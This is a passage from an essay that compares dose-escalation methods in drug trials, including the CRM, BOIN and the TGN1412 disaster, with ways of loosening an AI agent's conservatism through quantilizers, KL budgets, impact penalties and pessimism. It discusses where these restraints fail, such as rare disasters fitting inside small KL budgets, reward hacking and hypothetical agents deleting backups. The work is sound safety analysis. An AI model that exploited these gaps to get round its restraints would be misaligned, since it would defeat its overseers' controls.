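O'Quigley and Conaway see no fundamental difference between overdose control and a CRM that weights distances above and below the target differently. Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, object that the nearest-dose rule ignores both the uncertainty of the estimates and the ethics of overdosing. They propose a rule with one extra parameter that sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer overdoses.

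### How completed trials turned out

*Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) reviewed 53 cancer trials published between January 2003 and September 2013. Each trial used the CRM, its overdose-control form or a version for late side effects. The trials typically enrolled 25 to 35 patients over two years and tested five doses. The average rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 18 per cent overall and 36 per cent at doses above the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). On average, 39 per cent of patients received the MTD, and 74 per cent received either the MTD or the dose next to it.

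This is decent evidence that investigators can use the CRM without injuring an unusual number of people, but weaker evidence that the trials found the right dose. In a completed trial, "the MTD" means the dose the trial chose, which may not be the true MTD. A trial that settled on a wrong dose early and stayed there would treat most of its patients at "the MTD" and so improve the average.

Simulations avoid this problem. According to *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose*, in the first scenario of the 1990 paper, with six doses and a target toxicity rate of 20 per cent, the CRM found the right dose about 45 per cent of the time and 22 per cent of patients had toxicities.

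Most Phase I trials still don't use the CRM. Wheeler and colleagues cite a count in which 59 of 1,712 Phase I trials published between 2008 and 2014 used it. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, which reviewed trials from 2020 to 2022, found that the share using the 3+3 had fallen from 88 to 74 per cent, while use of the CRM and BOIN had increased.

### When early patients decide the trial

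Oron and Hoff argue that averages hide how much one CRM trial differs from the next. They simulated trials of 32 patients in cohorts of two, with six doses and a target of 30 per cent. In one scenario, the CRM gave the true MTD to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first, but in 14 per cent of the trials it gave that dose to no more than two. In another scenario, the trials started at the true MTD, but about a fifth of them left that dose immediately and never returned to it.

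To find the cause, they used the same 32 imaginary patients each time, each with a fixed tolerance for the drug, and changed only the order of enrollment. The results varied nearly as much as before. The Bayesian update itself does not depend on order, since the same results at the same doses always give the same weights. Order matters because the early results determine which doses later patients receive, and therefore which results the investigators see. After a few cohorts, two more patients usually shift the estimates too little to change the dose.

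About half of the simulated trials had given the same dose five times in a row by the eighth cohort, and 80 to 90 per cent had by the twelfth. Some statisticians treat this repetition as a sign that the dose is right, and even as a reason to stop the trial. Oron and Hoff found little evidence that trials that settled on a dose early were more often right.

They compared the CRM with an up-and-down design, which makes little use of earlier results. In its one-patient form, the dose goes down after any DLT and up after two patients in a row without one. For this comparison, they simulated 2,000 trials of 25 patients each, drawing a new set of true toxicity rates for every trial.

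| Share of simulated trials | CRM, 7 doses | Up-and-down, 7 doses | CRM, 4 doses | Up-and-down, 4 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true MTD | 53.0% | 51.3% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Gave the true MTD to at least half of patients | 43.3% | 11.9% | 71.0% | 36.3% |
| Gave it to fewer patients than an equal split across doses would | 29.4% | 13.7% | 17.7% | 4.3% |

The CRM finds the MTD no more reliably than this very simple rule. More of its trials go very well for their patients, but more also go badly. An interval design from the same family as BOIN was about as erratic as the CRM, so Bayesian priors are not the main cause of the erratic results. Oron and Hoff blame the practice of always treating patients at the current best estimate of the MTD. They also cite a proof that no design that does this is guaranteed to reach the MTD for every possible dose–toxicity curve, however many patients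 it enrols.

In their reply, *Discussion of “Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs”*, Carlin, Zhong and Koopmeiners (2013) accepted that this was an important drawback and called the CRM "sticky". They and Cheung nevertheless argued that the CRM's high chance of identifying the MTD outweighs the problem. This is a fair defence against the 3+3, which is worse at finding the MTD, but a weaker one against the up-and-down design, which found it about as often in these simulations.

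### Bandit and level-set versions

The theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, explains this stickiness. The CRM is a greedy strategy, meaning it always takes the option with the best current estimate. Greedy strategies can get stuck because they stop collecting information about options that look second best.

A common remedy is Thompson sampling, which draws one curve at random according to the current weights and uses the best dose for that curve. After the first cohort in the worked example, it would choose level 1 with probability 0.16, level 3 with probability 0.36 and level 4 with probability 0.48. A no-skipping rule would replace level 4 with level 3. The choice becomes less random as the weight concentrates on one curve. Kojima, whose BOIN simulations appear in the previous section, applied bandit methods to designs of that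 type.

In medicine, the objection to exploration is ethical. O'Quigley and Conaway hold that a trial may not give a patient a worse dose to gain information for future patients. They do describe a mild form of exploration, which chooses at random between the dose just above the target and the dose just below it. Exploration also does not always reduce the variability between trials. Oron and Hoff tested one design built to balance treatment against experimentation and found that it left this variability unchanged.

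A level-set method is used to find the boundary between doses whose DLT rate is below the target and doses whose rate is above it. A cautious version gives only doses that, on the data so far, are probably below the boundary, and picks the most informative of these. With a 0.25 limit on the probability of excess toxicity, levels 1 to 3 qualify after the first cohort of the example. Level 3 is the most informative of them because its predicted DLT rate varies most across the three curves (0.45, 0.20 and 0.04).

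This may suit the company with the server agent better than the CRM does. The company wants to know which settings are tolerable, and a server cluster, unlike a patient, isn't owed the best available treatment. But the customers who depend on the cluster may object to being part of an experiment.

### When no harm has occurred yet

Without a prior, the CRM cannot start. If no patient has had a DLT, the curve that fits the data best puts the DLT probability at zero for every dose, however high. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that investigators who want to do without a prior must therefore escalate by some fixed rule until the first DLT, and only then let the model take over. In a trial that does use a prior, the early steps depend heavily on it. The three patients without a DLT at level 2 can justify three different decisions:

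| Prior weights on k = 0.5, 1 and 2 | Estimate at level 2 | Estimate at level 3 | Estimate at level 4 | Dose nearest the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | Level 4 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.40 | Level 3 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.47 | Level 2 |

The prior's influence weakens slowly as more patients are added. Oron and Hoff ran the same CRM with three priors in a scenario where the highest of six doses was the true MTD. After 32 patients, the CRM picked that dose in 41 per cent of trials under a prior that encouraged escalation, 29 per cent under a moderate prior, and 7 per cent under a prior that strongly favoured the lower doses.

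The leukaemia trial shows the same dependence at doses that nobody received. Its report, *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)*, gives initial guesses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.33 and 0.50, based on the investigator's experience and the literature. After 18 patients, the final estimates were 0.06, 0.12, 0.17, 0.36 and 0.53. The guesses may have been excellent, but no patient received the second or fifth dose, so the estimates for those two come from the guesses and the assumed curve, adjusted by results at other doses.

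Investigators can check how their prior will affect dose choices before anyone is at risk. Wheeler and colleagues recommend working out which dose the model would choose after every possible set of results in the next few cohorts, and simulating unlikely cases, such as several harmless doses followed by a very toxic one. Both checks would take an AI developer little effort.

### A curve for conservatism settings

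To use the CRM on its server agent, the company would need a function that gives the probability of a counted harm at every setting, including untried ones. For a drug, researchers can base their initial guesses at these probabilities on experience with related compounds, but the company has no comparable record of what its agent does at q = 0.05.

If the agent is a quantilizer, its 1/q cap on how much likelier any action can become supplies part of the curve. Treat each run as one choice from the trusted distribution. If the safe policy causes an outage in a fraction h of runs, the agent's outage rate at setting q is at most h/q. A simple one-parameter curve that respects this limit is

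$$h(q) = h\,q^{-a}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

If a is 0, loosening the agent adds no outages, and if a is 1, it adds as many as the cap allows. Suppose h is 1 in 10,000, the company will accept 1 outage in 1,000 runs, and it gives equal weight to a = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Estimated outages per 10,000 runs | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
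| After 3,000 quiet runs at q = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

The target is 10 outages per 10,000 runs, so the CRM would select q = 0.05 both before the agent's first run and after 3,000 runs without an outage. The three curves predict 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 outages in those runs, so seeing none is unsurprising under any of them and does little to distinguish them.

Overdose control with a limit of 0.25 would hold the agent at q = 0.1, because the probability that q = 0.05 exceeds the target is 33 per cent at the start and still 28 per cent after the quiet runs. About 5,000 quiet runs at q = 0.5 would lower that probability to 25 per cent, and so would about 500 at q = 0.1, where the curves are further apart. But a company that had given the worst case a weight of 10 per cent could have gone to q = 0.05 without testing anything.

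The cap also depends on knowing h. If the agent draws its options from a learned imitation of the engineers, h is the imitation's harm rate, which may be higher than the engineers' own. An impact penalty gives no cap, because an agent can satisfy the penalty and still take, with certainty, an action the engineers would almost never take. With such a penalty, the company would have to guess the whole curve, and it should allow for a sudden jump in harm.

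Suppose the company considers two curves for such an agent. Both put the outage rate at 1 in 10,000 for every setting tried so far. At the next setting, one puts the rate at 2 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 10. If the company gives the second curve a probability of 5 per cent, its estimate for the next setting is about 5 outages in 1,000 runs, five times the target. A million quiet runs at the earlier settings would not change that estimate, because both curves predict those runs equally well. The CRM's power curve excludes this possibility. Under it, every quiet run at a tight setting also lowers the estimated outage rate at looser ones, and whether that is justified depends on how harm changes as the setting loosens.

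## Does a conservatism setting behave like a dose?

Escalation designs rely on three properties of a drug's dose. Toxicity rises with the dose, so when one dose proves too toxic, investigators can rule out every higher one. Neighbouring doses carry similar risks, so good results at one dose are some reason to try the next. Doses are also measured in fixed units, so 100 milligrams is the same amount in the trial and in later use, and doubling the dose is a comparable step from 50 milligrams or from 100.

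Real drugs have these properties only roughly. Hather and Mackey's worst case for the 3+3 is a drug whose toxicity stays at zero and then jumps between one dose and the next. Unlike a drug, a conservatism setting is defined mathematically, so AI developers can work out some of its behaviour without a trial.

### Quantilizers limit the harm of each step

Suppose the company lowers its quantilizer's q, the best-scoring fraction of the engineers' actions from which the agent picks, to a smaller value q′. The top q′ of the engineers' actions lies entirely inside the top q, so the looser agent has no new actions available and only takes some of the old ones more often. At q, it takes each action in its range 1/q times as often as the engineers do. At q′, it takes the remaining ones 1/q′ times as often. No action therefore becomes more than q/q′ times as likely as it was before the step. (An action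 on the edge of the range, which the agent takes at a reduced rate, obeys the same limit.) If no action has negative harm, the expected harm H satisfies

$$H(q') \le \frac{q}{q'}\,H(q).$$

Halving q at most doubles the expected harm. This limit holds whether harm is measured in lost money, lost data or the number of outages. Drug developers have no such guarantee when they double a dose.

The step bound is often tighter than the 1/q cap, which compares the agent with the engineers. If the engineers cause 10 outages in 10,000 runs, the cap at q = 0.1 is 100 outages in 10,000 runs. But if the agent's true rate at q = 0.2 is 4 in 10,000, moving to q = 0.1 can raise it to 8 in 10,000 at most. The company can only estimate that true rate, and if its estimate is too low, the limit it calculates will also be too low.

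The derivation also holds only if the trusted distribution and the ranking stay fixed. If the company retrains its scoring model between two steps, the new top fifth may contain actions that were outside the old top half. A shifting trusted distribution causes a similar problem. In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from models of human behaviour, a commenter suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its ordinary performance improves over time. If the company did this with a quantilizer at q = 0.5, an action's probability could double each round, reaching 32 times its original value after five rounds, while the setting stayed at 0.5. The post's author thinks gradual improvement is better than asking for superhuman performance directly, but finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to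 a very dangerous model.

Hidden benefits also invalidate the bound. Suppose 5 per cent of the engineers' actions are security patches, which earn no score. At q = 0.5 the agent never installs one, so the servers become easier to attack even though no single action does any damage. If we count a patch as negative harm, total harm can rise from about zero to a serious level in one step, far more than doubling. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when the score can omit unlimited benefits as well as unlimited costs, only plain imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee.

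The bound also covers only one-off choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the agent applies q separately to each choice. Halving q can double the probability of each action, so it can multiply the probability of the disaster by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The company could apply q to whole runs instead, but it would then need a trusted distribution of whole runs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to settings in which each action affects the next situation. It describes its method as essentially a generalization of quantilization in repeated games, with an assumption that costs are independent. That assumption is doubtful for a disaster that requires ten coordinated actions.

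Carey's experiments show how far a trained quantilizer can be from the ideal one. He built quantilizers for three games with deliberately faulty scores, and in all three they did better on the true measure than an agent that maximized the faulty score. The results were mixed when compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, where the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In a driving game and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game where a theoretical guarantee applied, but even the faulty score showed no clear trend there as q fell.

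Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples of human play and approximated the ideal distribution. With 380 recorded pinball games, the top hundredth is about four games. A network trained on four games makes its own copying errors, which may include actions that a network trained at a larger q would never take, and the step bound doesn't cover those actions.

### KL regularization and the size of a step

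Under KL regularization, the company loosens the agent by lowering β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that the best policy multiplies the reference odds between two actions by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the gap between their scores. Halving β squares this factor, which has little effect when the factor is near 1 and a great effect when it is large. The table compares repeated halvings of β with repeated halvings of q for the earlier example, in which engineers delete old backups in one case out of a thousand and deletion scores 10 points more than the alternatives.

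| | Start | 1 halving | 2 halvings | 3 halvings | 4 halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Chance of deletion with KL regularization | 0.27% | 0.73% | 5.2% | 75% | 99.99% |
| q | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Chance of deletion with a quantilizer | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The first halving of β adds less than half a percentage point, while the third adds about 70. A company that used the first two steps to predict the third would greatly underestimate its effect.

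The meaning of β also depends on the scale of the score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a good value of β for one system may be a poor guide to another. Doubling the scores doesn't affect a quantilizer, which uses only their ranking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked decently against reward hacking, though a different restraint, gradient regularization, usually did better. The researchers tuned the strength of each restraint separately for every model size. They could try bad settings because the only harm was a failed training run.

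The company can make its steps more uniform by measuring them in 1/β. If all scores lie within a range of width W, raising 1/β by δ multiplies the best policy's probability of taking any action by at most $e^{\delta W}$. With W = 10, raising 1/β by 0.069 at most doubles the expected value of any non-negative harm. Going from β = 10 to β = 1 then takes 13 steps, the first of which lowers β to 5.9. This gives KL regularization a step bound like the quantilizer's, but only if the score has a known range and training finds the best policy.

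### A small average divergence can hide a rare disaster

Developers often choose a target KL divergence and let training adjust β to stay near it (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). The conservatism setting is then this target, measured in nats, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose an event has probability ε under the engineers' policy. The agent raises it to p and scales down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

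$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If ε is one in a million and the budget is 1 nat, p can reach about 0.095, where the first term is 1.09 and the second is −0.09. An event that the engineers would cause once in a million runs can therefore happen in 9.5 per cent of runs. The budget allows this because KL divergence is an average of log-ratios. The log of a 95,000-fold increase is only about 11.5 nats, and the average gives it a weight of 0.095.

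Shrinking the budget reduces the risk less than one might expect. A budget of 0.1 nats allows the event a probability of about 1.2 per cent, and 0.01 nats allows about 0.16 per cent. The first hundredth of a nat can make the event about 1,600 times as likely, while the other 0.99 nats multiply its probability by only about another 60. For rare events, the largest relative jump comes at the first step away from the safe policy, where a trial designer would expect the least risk.

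People discussing AI safety online have proposed loosening an agent by letting its divergence from a known-safe policy grow in increments. One objection raised there is that a KL budget may protect against random error but not against an optimizer. A random change of 1 nat would probably be spread over many unimportant habits. An agent looking for the highest score will use the nat wherever it raises the score most, and every safe policy may have an unsafe one nearby, because a small part of a policy's behaviour can make it unsafe. The 9.5 per cent calculation supports this objection. If the one-in-a-million event scores higher than the alternatives, which all score the same, the policy that gives it a 9.5 per cent probability is the best one within a budget of 1 nat.

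### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

Kwa and colleagues divide the score into an action's true value and an error. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, then however small the KL budget, some policy within it has an arbitrarily high average score.

The proof works by shifting a little probability onto extreme errors. To add 10 points to its average score, an agent needs an error of size t in about 10/t of its runs. Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t³ under the engineers' policy. If t is 1,000, the agent needs such an error in 1 per cent of runs, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from that policy. If t is a million, it needs one in only 0.001 per cent of runs, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the probability of such errors were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence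 would be about 10 nats for both values of t.

When the true value is not heavy-tailed, its average returns to that of the reference policy as the divergence shrinks. The agent's score rises sharply but the company gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, since the theorem predicts a useless agent, not a destructive one. By the same argument, however, if the harm from the engineers' possible actions is heavy-tailed, some policy within any KL budget has arbitrarily high expected harm. Whether a given agent reaches such a policy depends on whether pursuing its score leads there.

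They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the average true value without limit. In medical terms, a high enough dose could produce any level of average benefit. This can fail when the error depends on the true value. In one of their counterexamples, the true value follows a bell curve around zero, and the error averages zero but is noisy only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre actions with large positive errors, so an agent that selects for ever higher scores ends up with an average true value of zero.

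That example uses a rule that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. They show that for this rule too, if the independent error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's usefulness may therefore peak at some q and decline below it. The step bound still holds below that q, but the company would be accepting a higher limit on harm for less benefit.

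The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and the results mostly looked like bell curves, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one in 1 per cent of cases would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is decent evidence of light tails in those models, but they were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Light-tailed scores also don't rule out overoptimization. In earlier experiments, true performance fell when developers optimized too hard against such models, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and true value.

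Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. Its order α sets how much more:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The order makes a large difference to the one-in-a-million event when the budget is 1 nat:

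| Order of the divergence | Highest probability the event can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.13% |
| Infinite (a likelihood-ratio cap) | 0.00027% |

The infinite-order case is the likelihood-ratio cap that a quantilizer with q = 0.37 satisfies. An algorithm called conformal policy control also relies on such a cap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails where a KL budget can fail to do so. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, higher-order budgets also kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted one.

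This protection also limits useful rare actions. If an engineer's brilliant repair has a probability of one in a thousand, a cap of 1 nat lets the agent use it at most 2.7 times in a thousand. A KL budget of the same size would let the repair become common, but it would let a rare disastrous action become common just as easily.

### Does measured impact track harm?

An agent with an impact penalty chooses the action that maximizes u − μR, where u is the action's utility, R is its measured impact and μ is the penalty weight. Lowering μ raises the scores of high-impact actions more than those of low-impact ones, so if the agent's choice changes, the new action has at least as much measured impact as the old one. If a trial counted measured impact as toxicity, toxicity would therefore stay the same or rise each time μ was lowered.

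But the company cares about harm, which can differ from the amount of change that Armstrong and Levinstein's measure tracks. Deleting a backup barely changes the tracked facts until a main disk fails, while moving work between machines changes power use, network traffic and next month's bill.

In the earlier example, the agent could restart a stuck service (2 points, impact 1) or pack the work onto fewer machines (10 points, impact 20). Suppose it can do only one job a night and has a third option, deleting the backups (3 points, impact 0.5). The agent does nothing while μ is above 6, deletes the backups between 6 and about 0.36, and packs the work onto fewer machines below 0.36. Packing may be safe if those machines have spare capacity. The most harmful behaviour therefore appears as soon as the agent starts doing anything, and disappears when the company loosens the setting further.

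The change at 0.36 is also abrupt, with measured impact jumping from 0.5 to 20. Smaller steps in μ would not help, because the agent has no action with an impact in between. A real agent would have many more options and might change more gradually, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, so Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about a narrow usable range is reasonable. The units aren't fixed either, since the same μ may allow quite different behaviour if the designers add a thousand facts about the weather to the list.

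### What pessimism guarantees

The strongest guarantee against unknown disasters belongs to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, whose setting κ is the fraction of its belief covered by the models it plans against. Their theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of the main disks and the backups together. It limits the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time:

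$$P(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\kappa}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the initial probability that the agent gives to a model that agrees with the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter write $w_E$ as a constant times the initial probability of the true model. Before E happens, the evidence can't distinguish the two models, so runs without E never count against the zero-reward model. As long as κ is high enough to keep that model in the agent's set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something better or hands the decision to its mentor.

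The company doesn't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it. The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, not just one run. But the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that a program of limited complexity could recognize E. Also, no computer could run the agent except with very simple sets of models.

The setting is hard to use as a dose, because nobody knows $w_E$. If it is one in a million, κ = 0.99999999 limits the lifetime probability to 1 per cent, while κ = 0.99 gives a limit of 10,000, which is meaningless for a probability. Doubling 1 − κ doubles the limit, much as halving q doubles the quantilizer's. But the quantilizer's bound relates the harm at one setting to the harm at the next, so the company can start from what it has measured. Cohen and Hutter's bound depends on the unknown $w_E$ instead, and the company can't tell from a quiet month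 at κ = 0.999 how close the agent is to dropping the gloomy model.

When the agent does drop a model, its behaviour can change completely. In the unlabelled disk example, the agent keeps every such disk at κ = 0.97 and deletes every one just below 0.96. The same setting can also become less cautious over time. If new evidence cuts the probability of the database model from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, the agent starts deleting at κ = 0.97, even though nobody has changed the setting. But Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of decisions by the mentor would strengthen their guarantee by raising the agent's confidence in the true model.

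κ doesn't measure how closely the agent imitates its mentor. For example, suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. In the long run, the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of κ. That is sensible behaviour, but it means that raising κ towards 1 doesn't make the agent copy the mentor, whereas setting q to 1 makes a quantilizer copy the engineers exactly.

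Some versions of pessimism are smoother. The worst-case reward in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* moves from the average reward towards the worst possible reward as its β falls. Suppose deleting a disk is worth 1 point with a probability of 96 per cent and −20 points otherwise. The average is 0.16. The pessimistic value is 0.07 when β is 100 and −1.5 when β is 10, and it approaches −20 as β approaches zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest pessimistic value would still switch abruptly from deleting the disk to keeping it at some β between 10 and 100. A language model also trained with a KL penalty would change its probabilities gradually.

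### When loosening reduces harm

Some treatments do harm at both ends of the dose range. Too little of the blood thinner warfarin leaves a patient exposed to clots, and too much causes bleeding. Bleeding rises with the dose, so investigators who counted only bleeding would see an ordinary toxicity curve and might conclude that the lowest dose was the safest. If they also counted clots, total harm would fall and then rise as the dose increased, and the FDA's warning about using BOIN when toxicity doesn't rise steadily with dose would apply.

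An AI agent can have the same problem, because its cautious default also causes harm. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. For a quantilizer, the trouble may be that the engineers make mistakes. Suppose that in 10,000 runs they cause ten outages through botched changes, which score badly, and lose data once by deleting backups, which scores best of all. The company's planned values of q then give these results:

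| Harms per 10,000 runs | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages from botched changes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data losses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The quantilizer's step bound holds at every step because it limits only how fast harm can rise. BOIN, an escalation design, does worse. With a target of 10 harms per 10,000 runs, its boundaries are about 8 and 12. If the company counts both kinds of harm and its estimates are accurate, the rate of 11 at q = 1 falls between the boundaries. The company would then stay at q = 1 indefinitely, although q = 0.5 is more than five times safer.

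If the company counts only outages, the boundaries still keep the agent at q = 1, where the outage rate is 10. But if a lucky early batch brings the observed rate below 8, the company moves the agent to q = 0.5. It then sees no outages, and BOIN recommends loosening at every review until the agent reaches q = 0.05, where it loses data 20 times as often as the engineers did.

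## Where to start and how far to step

In the 3+3, BOIN and CRM designs, investigators choose the next dose based on the results so far. There are no results before the first patient, so that patient's safety depends on how well the investigators chose the starting dose. A developer who plans to make an AI agent less conservative must likewise choose a starting setting and decide how far to move it at each step.

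### How investigators choose the first dose

Investigators usually begin with animal studies to find the highest dose that causes no harm, called the no observable adverse effect level (NOAEL). For cancer drugs, they traditionally scale the animal results to humans by weight and then reduce the dose by a safety factor, according to *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, a guide from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). The lower dose protects the first patients but is less likely to help them. Newer mathematical models account for differences between human and animal receptors, the molecules to which a drug binds. AACR reports that these models have supported higher starting doses.

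The other method is to start below the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes both methods. It explains that a drug's effective dose is the administered dose multiplied by a constant for how strongly the drug binds to its target in the species receiving it. Researchers can estimate this constant for humans by experimenting on human cells before anyone takes the drug.

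The two methods can give very different starting doses. Suppose the highest dose of a drug known to be harmless in animals is 50 mg/kg, and investigators divide it by a safety factor of 100 to start people at 0.5 mg/kg. If the drug binds 1,000 times more strongly to the human target, that dose acts like 500 mg/kg in the animals, ten times the harmless dose. If human cells begin to respond at the equivalent of 0.001 mg/kg, a MABEL-based trial would start at least 500 times lower.

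The NOAEL means even less when a drug barely acts on the animals. In November 2005 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British learned society, warned that most monoclonal antibodies, proteins engineered to bind to one target, have this problem. A trial four months later showed how dangerous it could be.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells directly. Its developer, TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the others. On 13 March 2006, at a private trials unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received 0.1 mg/kg of the drug and two received a placebo.

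Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that all six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of receiving the drug. A surge of immune signalling proteins called cytokines drove the reaction. Within 12 to 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) adds that the damage led to amputations of fingers and toes.

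TeGenero had set the starting dose at a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals. St. Clair (2008) notes in *The calm after the cytokine storm* that the animal studies had not predicted the reaction. A subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the drug's target may explain why the drug was so much more potent in people.

The trial had a cautious plan for escalation. Later groups were to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, and before each increase the investigators were to observe the previous group for at least 14 days and get a safety board's approval. These precautions did not help because the first dose was toxic.

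The investigators also gave the men that dose too close together. They started one infusion every ten minutes from 8:00, so the sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. The men's headaches began a median of 60 minutes after their infusions. The investigators therefore had almost no chance to see a reaction in the first man before they dosed the last.

A two-hour gap between volunteers would probably have limited the harm to one man, but only if the investigators had treated severe headache and muscle pain as reasons to stop. The men's blood pressure fell only three and a half to nearly five hours after the infusion. Blood tests would have taken even longer, because the protocol required the eight-hour samples to go to an outside laboratory, and the results were not available as the men deteriorated. A safe gap has to cover both the time a harm takes to appear and the time people need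 to recognize it.

The Royal Statistical Society's working party also used the trial to show how little a count conveys on its own. All six men on the drug reacted and neither of the two on placebo did. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives this result a probability of 0.036 if the drug made no difference. That is fairly weak evidence by ordinary scientific standards, yet nobody doubted that the drug was responsible. People were convinced by the timing of the reactions and by the knowledge that a placebo almost never causes such an illness. An escalation rule that only counts DLTs ignores both the timing and this background knowledge.

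### One person first

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff to investigate. For trials of novel and potentially higher-risk drugs, the group recommended dosing one person first and waiting long enough for adverse reactions to develop before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). In its final report, the group also called for conservative dosing and for regulators to have access to independent experts (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, 2006).

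Since May 2006, the British medicines regulator had been seeking outside expert advice before approving the first human trial of any monoclonal antibody, or of any other drug that acted on the immune system in a new way.

The Royal Statistical Society called the gap between dosing one volunteer and the next the "proper interval" and wanted every protocol to justify both its length and the size of each dose step. It cited industry guidance that the interval should be at least as long as the drug takes to reach its peak concentration or effect. It suggested that investigators might wait longer early in a trial, until the concentration has fallen back to a low level. The industry guidance also recommended giving an intravenous dose over at least an hour, whereas the TGN1412 infusions took three to six minutes.

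Treating people one at a time helps most when a dose harms nearly everyone. Suppose a dose would harm each of six people independently with probability p. If all six receive it together, the expected number harmed is 6p. If investigators treat them one at a time and stop at the first harm, the expected number harmed is $1-(1-p)^6$.

| Chance that the dose harms a given person | Expected number harmed, all six together | Expected number harmed, one at a time |
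|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.059 |

For a rare harm the order makes almost no difference, because six people will probably all avoid it either way.

For the company with the server agent, the equivalent is to loosen the setting on one cluster and wait before loosening it on the rest. This could work better for software than for drugs, because all the clusters run copies of the same agent. A fault at a new setting is likely to affect many of them in the same way, so one cluster would often be enough to reveal it. The precaution would fail if the harm took longer to appear than the company waited, or if the first cluster lacked whatever triggers it.

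### A first setting for the agent

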